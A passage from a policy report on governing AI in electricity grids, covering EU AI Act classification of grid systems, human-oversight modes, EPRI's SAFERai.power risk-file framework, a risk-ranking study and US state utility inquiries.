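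The Kalman-filter models could offer a compromise, because the shape of each effect stays fixed and only about ten multipliers in each half-hourly model change from day to day. Engineers could validate the model with each multiplier up to 20 percent above or below its starting value, record the values daily, and stop the adjustment when any multiplier reaches the edge of that range. They could also run a copy with fixed multipliers. If the copy's errors grew while the adjusted forecast stayed accurate, they would know that demand had changed and that the forecast now depended on the adjustment. In a lockdown, the multipliers might reach their limits within days, and forecasters would have to take over, as they did in 2020.

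## The EU AI Act: safety components in electricity supply

The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor some AI systems after deployment, but probably not those that forecast load. Its heaviest duties, which start on December 2, 2027, apply to "high-risk" systems. On the grid, that means AI used as a safety component. The European Commission interprets "safety component" narrowly, so much of the AI that grid companies use today will probably not qualify.

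### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has fewer. A grid company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

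The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

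Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in data centres. A voltage controller fits this description less well than a fire alarm does, because a grid cannot run without voltage control.

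The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting a need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. In each case the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft appeared in May, before the definition changed. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date of the final version, which will not bind the courts.

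### Four grid systems

A day-ahead load forecaster is almost certainly outside the high-risk category under the draft, which excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. The draft also excludes 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalance because their link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that their errors could affect the grid's stability. TR 5469, the guide to AI in functional safety, is stricter about complex forecasts that set reserves.

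It is uncertain whether a congestion adviser is a safety component. It looks like an optimisation tool if its purpose is to reduce payments to generators for changing their output, but more like a safety component if its purpose is to stop overloads from damaging lines. Two examples in the draft support different answers. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability, is high-risk, but a tool that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that operators can switch loads is not.

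The Commission excludes the warning tool partly because a wrong prediction of an outage does not cause one. That is true of false alarms but does not account for missed ones. FirstEnergy's alarm program did harm in 2003 because it gave no warning, and an AI system that did the same job might or might not count as a safety component.

The adviser would still be high-risk if an operator had to approve its recommendations, because the draft classifies a system by its purpose. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. But the draft treats a specific recommendation as more than preparation, so the adviser would not qualify. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), McCann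 FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects it does more than these supporting tasks.

An automatic voltage controller is probably high-risk, because its failure could cause excessive voltage, which can damage equipment. Its provider could reply that the grid needs the controller to function, so it does not fit recital 55's description of a safety component. The provider could also cite independent overvoltage protection, since the draft takes account of backup systems that would prevent the harm. That argument is weaker for a grid than for a machine, because protecting equipment by disconnecting it can spread a blackout, as overvoltage protection helped to do in Spain in 2025 when it disconnected generators. The draft concentrates on physical damage and gives little guidance on harm to people who lose their supply.

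A tool that looks for damage in drone photographs of power lines could also be classified either way. Detecting a need for maintenance is one of the six safety functions, and missing a tree can have serious consequences, as it did on FirstEnergy's lines. However, the draft excludes predictive maintenance of roads and gas pipelines where other safeguards work independently. The tool is therefore probably not a safety component if inspectors still patrol the lines, but is more likely to be one if the company has stopped the patrols.

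In the Commission's reading, all four systems are high-risk only if the user is a "critical entity", a company that its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same voltage controller could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company but unregulated at a small local one. Critical entities do not have to tell suppliers their status, but they can require compliance in the purchase contract.

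### Duties before and after deployment

The Act addresses predictability mainly through Articles 9 and 15. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance of the tests. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state, and resilience to errors and faults. For a voltage controller, such errors and faults would include a faulty voltmeter and a tripped line that the grid model still shows as in service.

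Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use and check that any input data it controls are suitable. It must suspend use if the system may present a risk, which a grid company can do safely only if it has a fallback for the controller.

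For monitoring, Article 12 requires the system to log relevant events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a grid, since ERCOT found that some data problems could go undetected for longer. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by September 2, 2027. The Act sets no alarm threshold for drift, so a provider with a weak plan could detect it months late.

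Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. The usual deadline is 15 days, shortened to 10 days if someone has died and two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Spain and Portugal restored power within 16 hours of their 2025 blackout, so it is unclear whether a similar blackout would count as irreversible if AI caused it.

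The AI Act does not require providers to report near misses as serious incidents, for example when a conventional guard blocks a dangerous command from a learned controller and nobody suffers harm. North American rules, by contrast, require the owner of a remedial action scheme to analyse every operation, including harmless ones. A grid company could get the same information under the AI Act by insisting that the provider's monitoring plan cover blocked commands.

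### Human oversight at each speed

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. In full automation, nobody takes part in routine decisions. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human in command sets the goals and limits within which the AI works. Sharma and Pursiainen expect companies to combine the modes and switch between them. They make a conceptual argument and report no trials of how well people perform in each mode.

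They suggest full automation for balancing load within milliseconds, because people are too slow to do it. They assign steady operation to a human on the loop, restoration and reconfiguration to a human in the loop, and large crises to a human in command. The table shows how their modes apply to the different speeds of grid control.

| Time available | Suitable modes | A way to meet Article 14 | Main difficulty |
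|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Full automation within limits set by a human in command | Engineers test the limits, and operators can disable the AI between faults | Nobody can stop a wrong trip before it happens |
| Seconds to a few minutes | Human on the loop | Operators watch the remaining margin and can switch to a conventional controller | They may notice a problem too late |
| Minutes to hours | Human in the loop | Operators approve each action after an independent simulation | Approval can become a habit |
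| Days to years | Human in the loop | Engineers review studies and repeat the important ones | They may share the AI's wrong assumptions |

At the fastest speed, compliance depends on how a court reads "appropriate and proportionate". A strict reading would require that a person be able to override every action, which would rule out learned protection. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, so a looser reading is more likely. Limits set in advance would probably not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight during use. Operators would also need to see whether the AI was working properly and be able to disable it before the next fault.

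On a timescale of seconds, the difficulty is stopping the system in a safe state. If an operator stops a voltage controller while voltage is rising and the controller freezes, voltage may soon exceed its limit. The stop button therefore has to start a conventional controller that can act in time, as in the Simplex design.

When operators have minutes to decide, they have time to reject a bad plan, but the operator tests described earlier would be needed to show that they do. Article 14 requires a design that makes operators aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

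### Who checks, and what happens after a change

Providers of safety components for electricity supply assess their own compliance with the Act. They check their quality management and technical documents against it, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, and they don't need an outside body's approval first. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. National authorities can inspect the documents later and order corrections. They also supervise grid systems built on general-purpose models, including when the same company supplies the model and the system. For most other uses, the EU's AI Office would supervise systems where one company supplies both.

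A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. The same happens if a company turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by connecting a language model to a voltage controller. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

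The Act is more flexible about learning than TR 5469, which treats every retrained model as new. A provider can define changes in advance, assess them once and describe them in the technical documents. For example, the provider might let a controller adjust its own settings within a tested range. A plan to retrain every month, with no further detail, would be much harder to defend because nobody could assess the retrained models in advance.

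### Thresholds without a numerical target

The Act requires the provider to set probabilistic thresholds but does not specify them. Suppose a learned voltage controller has to act in 50 emergencies a year. One provider accepts failure in 1 emergency in 100, or one failure every two years. Another accepts 1 in 10,000, or one every 200 years. By the 3/n rule, the first needs 300 successful trials and the second needs 30,000. Both providers have set a threshold, so an authority that objected to the first would have to argue that its threshold was not appropriate for the controller's purpose.

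Under IEC 61508, the failure target and the safety integrity level (SIL) would instead follow from the tolerable accident rate. The standard also calls for assessors with greater independence at higher SILs, whereas the AI Act allows self-assessment for all grid systems. The Act is more specific than the standard about training data, automation bias and monitoring by the provider after sale.

A provider could use the IEC 61508 target as its threshold under Article 9. The Act would then legally require the provider to keep checking that the system meets the target. Without such a target, the provider's documents can be complete and still not show whether the controller is safe enough.

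### Dates and missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The articles on monitoring and incident reports still apply from the 2026 date, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they probably have no effect on the grid until the rules that define such systems apply.

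Systems already in service before December 2, 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model type, so a supplier that sells one voltage controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2, 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, but it is unclear whether a state-owned grid company counts as a public authority. It is also unclear whether routine retraining would end the exemption, since an exempt system never had an assessment in which its provider could have planned for retraining.

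Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The first major one, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Taking effect does not by itself create the presumption. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development. Those standards matter more for a voltage controller, because good quality management does not show how accurate or robust the controller needs to be.

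To save time, the European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that pass a public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say that comments from the enquiry will go into the next version. The first edition might therefore still contain a serious gap that a grid expert found during the enquiry. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences.

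### Objections from industry

More than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They got a 16-month delay. Part of their case was strong, because the Commission had missed its own February 2026 deadline for the guidelines and the standards were late. The Digital Omnibus also acknowledges that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply.

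The new definition only partly resolves the objection. Optimisation tools are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. On a grid, many kinds of software error could lead to a blackout, if only indirectly, so the exception could cover many of these tools. The draft guidelines avoid this result by requiring a direct link to harm, but the amended definition does not contain the word "direct". Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious provider of a congestion adviser might reasonably prepare to comply.

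Companies also object to overlapping rules. Vogt and colleagues, including authors from Siemens, Hitachi Energy and a German grid company, find substantial regulatory and technical barriers to using AI in critical infrastructure. Incident reporting requirements clearly overlap. Critical entities already have to notify authorities of major disruptions, normally within 24 hours, and a blackout involving AI could require a second report from the provider on a different timetable.

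The EU replies that the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and so adds to existing safety law without duplicating it. Providers can also include the Act's risk management in processes they already run under other EU law. This is reasonable for a company that already works to IEC 61508, because it could keep one hazard analysis and add the AI risks to it. The Digital Omnibus goes further for regulated products by letting the Commission lift duties that other product laws already cover. But that power does not extend to the uses in Annex III, so a grid company cannot benefit from it.

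## SAFERai.power and the American utility inquiries

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act for electricity networks. Its utilities must follow NERC's general reliability standards, and a few states have begun to examine how utilities use AI. Utilities and technology companies are writing their own assurance framework, SAFERai.power. It should make AI systems easier to inspect and compare, but it is voluntary, and its published outline sets no minimum level of performance.

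### What the mandatory rules leave open

NERC's mandatory standards apply to AI mainly through duties that cover any tool. An AI system that interacts with operational technology must meet the cybersecurity standards on network perimeters (CIP-005), system security (CIP-007) and configuration changes (CIP-010), according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026). The 30-minute rule for real-time assessments applies whether or not AI contributes to them. None of these duties sets a maximum error for a learned model or requires anyone to test whether operators catch bad advice. NERC's white paper on AI in control rooms addresses some of these issues, but only as guidance.

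Companies also face penalties under NERC's enforcement rules, which cover unintentional violations as well as deliberate ones. The penalty depends partly on whether the company had a compliance programme and reported the violation itself. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether a violation caused by an AI decision would be penalised in the same way as one caused by a person. Generators that have promised capacity may also have to pay if AI dispatch fails during a shortage. Penalties give companies a reason to test their systems, but do not establish beforehand how much testing is enough.

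### An industry framework

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) announced SAFERai.power on August 6, 2026. The American Public Power Association lists 28 founding members: 20 power companies, five technology companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA, the grid operators MISO and PJM, and NERC. No state commission is on the list, although the announcement counts regulators among the members. Ann Rendahl, president of the state commissioners' national association, said such efforts can help establish best practices, T&D World reported.

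According to EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the project will design a standard risk file and guidance on autonomy in its first six months, then work on test protocols and pilots in the next six. Version 1.0, with templates for safety cases, should follow in months 13 to 18. The full open-source toolkit is targeted for 2028. Members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and each contributes about 80 hours of expert time.

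### The AI System Risk File

The risk file is the minimum evidence for any significant use of AI. EPRI divides the evidence between supplier and utility, because a utility can deploy a sound product unsafely. The supplier documents the product's version, purpose, limitations and validation. The utility documents what it has connected the product to, what it allows the product to do, how it trains staff and how it monitors the results.

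The following example risk file describes a fictional adviser that recommends when to connect shunt reactors, the coils that lower voltage, on a 345-kilovolt network. Its nine topics come from EPRI, but every entry is invented.

| Topic | Supplier's evidence | Utility's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recommends reactor switching up to 30 minutes ahead | One region with 12 reactors; never during restoration after a blackout |
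| Data | Simulated cases and three years of records from two other utilities | State estimator results every five minutes |
| Capabilities and limitations | No tests with more than two lines out | Protection settings unknown for 30% of local solar capacity |
| Autonomy and oversight | Advisory; the software cannot send commands | Operators approve each action; in drills they caught 54 of 60 bad recommendations |
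| Test results | Voltage left its limits in 0.4% of simulated cases | 6 of 410 recommendations were wrong in a 90-day trial in which nobody acted on them |
| Deployment conditions | Version 2.3, with fixed weights | Off if the state estimator fails; operators then follow a written voltage schedule |
| Monitoring | Warns customers within five days of finding a fault elsewhere | Compares predicted and measured voltage after each action |
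| Incidents | One at another utility, from a meter with its sign reversed; fixed in version 2.2 | Two recommendations based on old data; operators refused both |
| Reassessment triggers | New weights or training data | 200 MW of new solar or data-centre load, a new reactor, or any change in permissions |

A reviewer who reads both columns can find problems that are not visible in either one alone. The supplier's 0.4 percent comes from simulations that used some assumed protection settings for solar plants, and the utility does not know the real settings for nearly a third of those plants. Wrong settings of this kind contributed to the 2025 blackout in Spain.

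The utility's figures also allow a rough estimate of harm. At the rate seen in the trial, the adviser would make about 1,660 recommendations a year, 24 of them wrong. If operators missed one bad recommendation in ten, as they did in the drills, they would approve two or three wrong actions a year. The file does not establish whether that is acceptable, because EPRI's outline calls for test results but not a pass mark. The utility could set one by working out a tolerable failure rate from the hazard, as IEC 61508 requires for safety functions.

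EPRI has not yet specified what should trigger a reassessment, but it names causes of drift, including weather, network layout, demand patterns and the behaviour of small generators and batteries. A utility would do best to turn these into events that staff can recognise without debate. For example, "200 MW of new solar" is a more usable trigger than "a significant change in generation".

### Four steps of autonomy

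EPRI names four steps: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. It plans stronger safeguards as the possible consequences grow and as a system gains access, reach and the authority to send commands. The outline does not define the boundaries between these steps.

In one reading, an advisory version of the voltage adviser would display a recommendation and the operator would switch the reactor. Under supervised action, the software would switch it once the operator approved. Under guarded autonomy, the software would switch reactors itself within limits that engineers had tested. Exceptional autonomous use might cover a sudden rise in voltage, when the software could connect every available reactor without waiting for approval.

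A utility can move a system up these steps without changing the model. If the utility let the adviser operate reactors directly, nearly everything in the supplier's column would remain true, but the drill results would no longer apply because no operator would review the actions. EPRI plans a registry of each system's permissions, autonomy and risk tier, which would help staff notice such a change.

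### Ranking six systems by risk

EPRI has not yet published its risk tiers, but one of its researchers co-wrote a study with a fully worked method for comparing AI systems. The other researchers came from ETH Zürich, the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) and the French grid operator RTE. Heymann, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems in the energy sector*, ranked six systems used or proposed in electricity transmission by asking seven yes-or-no questions about each and counting every "yes" as added risk.

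| Criterion | "Yes" if | Weight from six experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-sensed data | Inputs come from people's reports or behaviour | 2–23% |
| Real-time data | The system uses live data for operational actions | 3–21% |
| Privacy | Inputs could identify people or households | 8–23% |
| Black box | Experts cannot readily interpret the model | 3–13% |
| Dynamic update | The model changes in service without human validation | 3–23% |
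| Automation | Outputs trigger actions without human approval | 10–24% |
| Wide harm | An error could spread beyond a local area | 18–29% |

In the base case, the seven criteria have equal weights of about 14 percent. To get the experts' weights, the researchers had each expert sort seven cards from least to most important, insert blank cards to widen the gaps, and say how many times more important the top card was than the bottom one. The first expert chose three times and inserted one blank. That gave the criteria values of 1, 1.4, 1.8, 1.8, 2.6, 2.6 and 3, which add up to 14.2. Wide harm was the top card, so its weight was 3/14.2, or 21 percent.

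The ranking method, PROMETHEE II, compares every pair of systems on every criterion. A system with a "no" beats one with a "yes" on that criterion. A system's net flow is the weighted share of comparisons it wins minus the share it loses, so a higher figure means less risk. The six systems have 22 "yes" answers in total, and with equal weights the net flow of a system with c "yes" answers is (22 − 6c)/35.

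| System | "Yes" answers | Net flow, equal weights | Usual place when weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that explains simulated supply shortages | 1 | 0.46 | 1st |
| ENTSO-E's demand forecaster | 2 | 0.29 | 2nd or 3rd |
| Language-model tool for renewable connection requests | 3 | 0.11 | 2nd or 3rd |
| Live estimates of Swiss electricity savings | 5 | −0.23 | 4th |
| Assessment of grid stability from live data | 5 | −0.23 | 5th |
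| Automatic control of the network's layout | 6 | −0.40 | 6th |

The study gives the demand forecaster's net flow as −0.29, but the forecaster's scores on the seven criteria average +0.29. The last column comes from simulations that drew weights at random between the lowest and highest. Automatic control came last every time. Its place below four of the other systems was certain, because it has every "yes" that they have and no choice of weights could rank it ahead of them. First place is less certain. The shortage tool came first in nearly all the simulations, but the actual weights of two of the six experts put the connection tool ahead of it.

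Heymann and colleagues chose PROMETHEE partly because it should keep a good result on one criterion from fully offsetting a bad result on another. With yes-or-no answers it doesn't, because the net flow is only a weighted count of "yes" answers. Under equal weights, a program that estimates household electricity savings therefore ties with one that judges whether the grid is stable.

Counting "yes" answers adds automation and wide harm separately, although the danger comes mostly from having both at once. If the voltage adviser used a neural network, it would have three "yes" answers, for live data, black box and wide harm, and letting it switch reactors on its own would add a fourth. Even then, it would rank as less risky than the Swiss savings estimates, both with equal weights and with the weights of three of the six experts. EPRI's planned assessment could avoid this problem because it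 adapts its questions to consequence, autonomy and authority to send commands.

One advantage of the ranking is that anyone can recalculate it. Heymann and colleagues estimate that Switzerland alone could have 3,000 to 6,000 AI systems to compare, and no regulator could read that many risk files closely. They present the ranking to demonstrate consistent comparison, not to judge which tasks are safe, and they recommend graded answers in future. A regulator could use it to decide which files to read first, provided that any system combining automation with the potential for widespread harm always had priority.

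### Three state inquiries

State commissions regulate the prices and service of many American utilities, and New York's has gone furthest on AI. On September 17, 2026, it ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on which types of AI they use and how, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the order as an audit of electric, gas and water utilities. The first reports were due within 60 days, or around November 16, and the commission will use them to consider what rules it needs. No findings appear to have been published by early December.

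Arizona started earlier but has asked for less. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) records that the commissioner opened a docket, the formal file for an inquiry, on March 24 to request information from utilities on AI in their operations, including forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases. The commission promised a workshop by the end of the year, which Mondaq expected in October, but no results seem to have appeared.

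Connecticut's attorney general and its consumer counsel, who represents utility customers, petitioned the state regulator in October for an "extensive" review of utilities' use of AI (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). The petition cites concerns about algorithmic errors, false information, cybersecurity and privacy (Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*). It seeks details of each system, the level of human oversight and the rules governing its use (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). That request is closer to a risk file than Arizona's, but the regulator has apparently not yet decided whether to act on it.

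A utility needs to start with an inventory of its AI, because it cannot monitor a model it does not know it has. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry opinion article, argues that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, much of it inside suppliers' products. But an inventory does not show that the systems are safe. A report could accurately describe the voltage adviser as "machine learning, control room, operator approval required" and leave out that operators miss one bad recommendation in ten. A commission would learn much more if it also asked, for each system, how often the fallback took over, how many recommendations operators refused, and when the utility last retested the model after a change.

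### Who writes the tests

Shared templates could help utilities notice failures sooner, but only if the utilities also share their incident records. Suppose a certain fault in a voltage adviser causes one incident every 40 years, on average, at a single utility. Twenty utilities using the same adviser would together see one every two years on average. EPRI's outline includes incidents in the risk file but does not say that members will exchange them. Without an exchange, one utility could record an incident while the other 19 remained unaware of the fault.

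The companies writing the tests will also have to pass them, which creates a potential conflict of interest. EPRI says that the fees reflect an organisation's size, buy no commercial advantage over the framework's design, and give every member equal access to the substantive work. This addresses the influence of large members over small ones, but not the interest most members share in selling or using AI systems. Government and nonprofit bodies may be able to join through a separate route, case by case.

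The members' interests conflict in useful ways. A utility buying an adviser wants strict evidence from the supplier, and the supplier wants the utility to document its own deployment just as thoroughly, in case something goes wrong. NERC, MISO and PJM have to deal with failures that spread from one company's network to another's. Industry experts know far more than outsiders about how these systems fail. The bigger weakness is that the outline names no independent reviewer who could refuse a system. By contrast, the owner of a remedial action scheme must satisfy a reliability coordinator before switching it on.

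EPRI says that the toolkit will collect evidence, draft documents and trigger reassessments, while people keep authority over consequential decisions. Part of the toolkit will use a language model to help gather information for assessments, so a reviewer would have to check its entries against the original records. EPRI's commitment to human authority concerns decisions made with the toolkit. It does not rule out AI that acts on the grid without approval, which the two highest steps of autonomy appear to allow.

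EEPower proposes a firmer rule for the grid, under which every action that changes it must trace back to a human decision or a procedure that people have approved, with a log that nobody can alter. The rule would permit automatic switching within tested limits, and investigators could reconstruct what happened. Following the rule would not show that the approved procedure was safe.

State commissions could supply some of the missing enforcement because they decide which costs utilities may recover from customers. EEPower suggests treating the deployment of an AI system as a capital investment, and retraining and monitoring as recurring costs. American utilities usually earn a profit on capital but only recover their running costs, so they would profit from installing a model but not from monitoring it. A commission could correct this by letting a utility recover a model's cost only if an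 independent engineer had checked the model's risk file, and by ending that recovery if the utility stopped monitoring.
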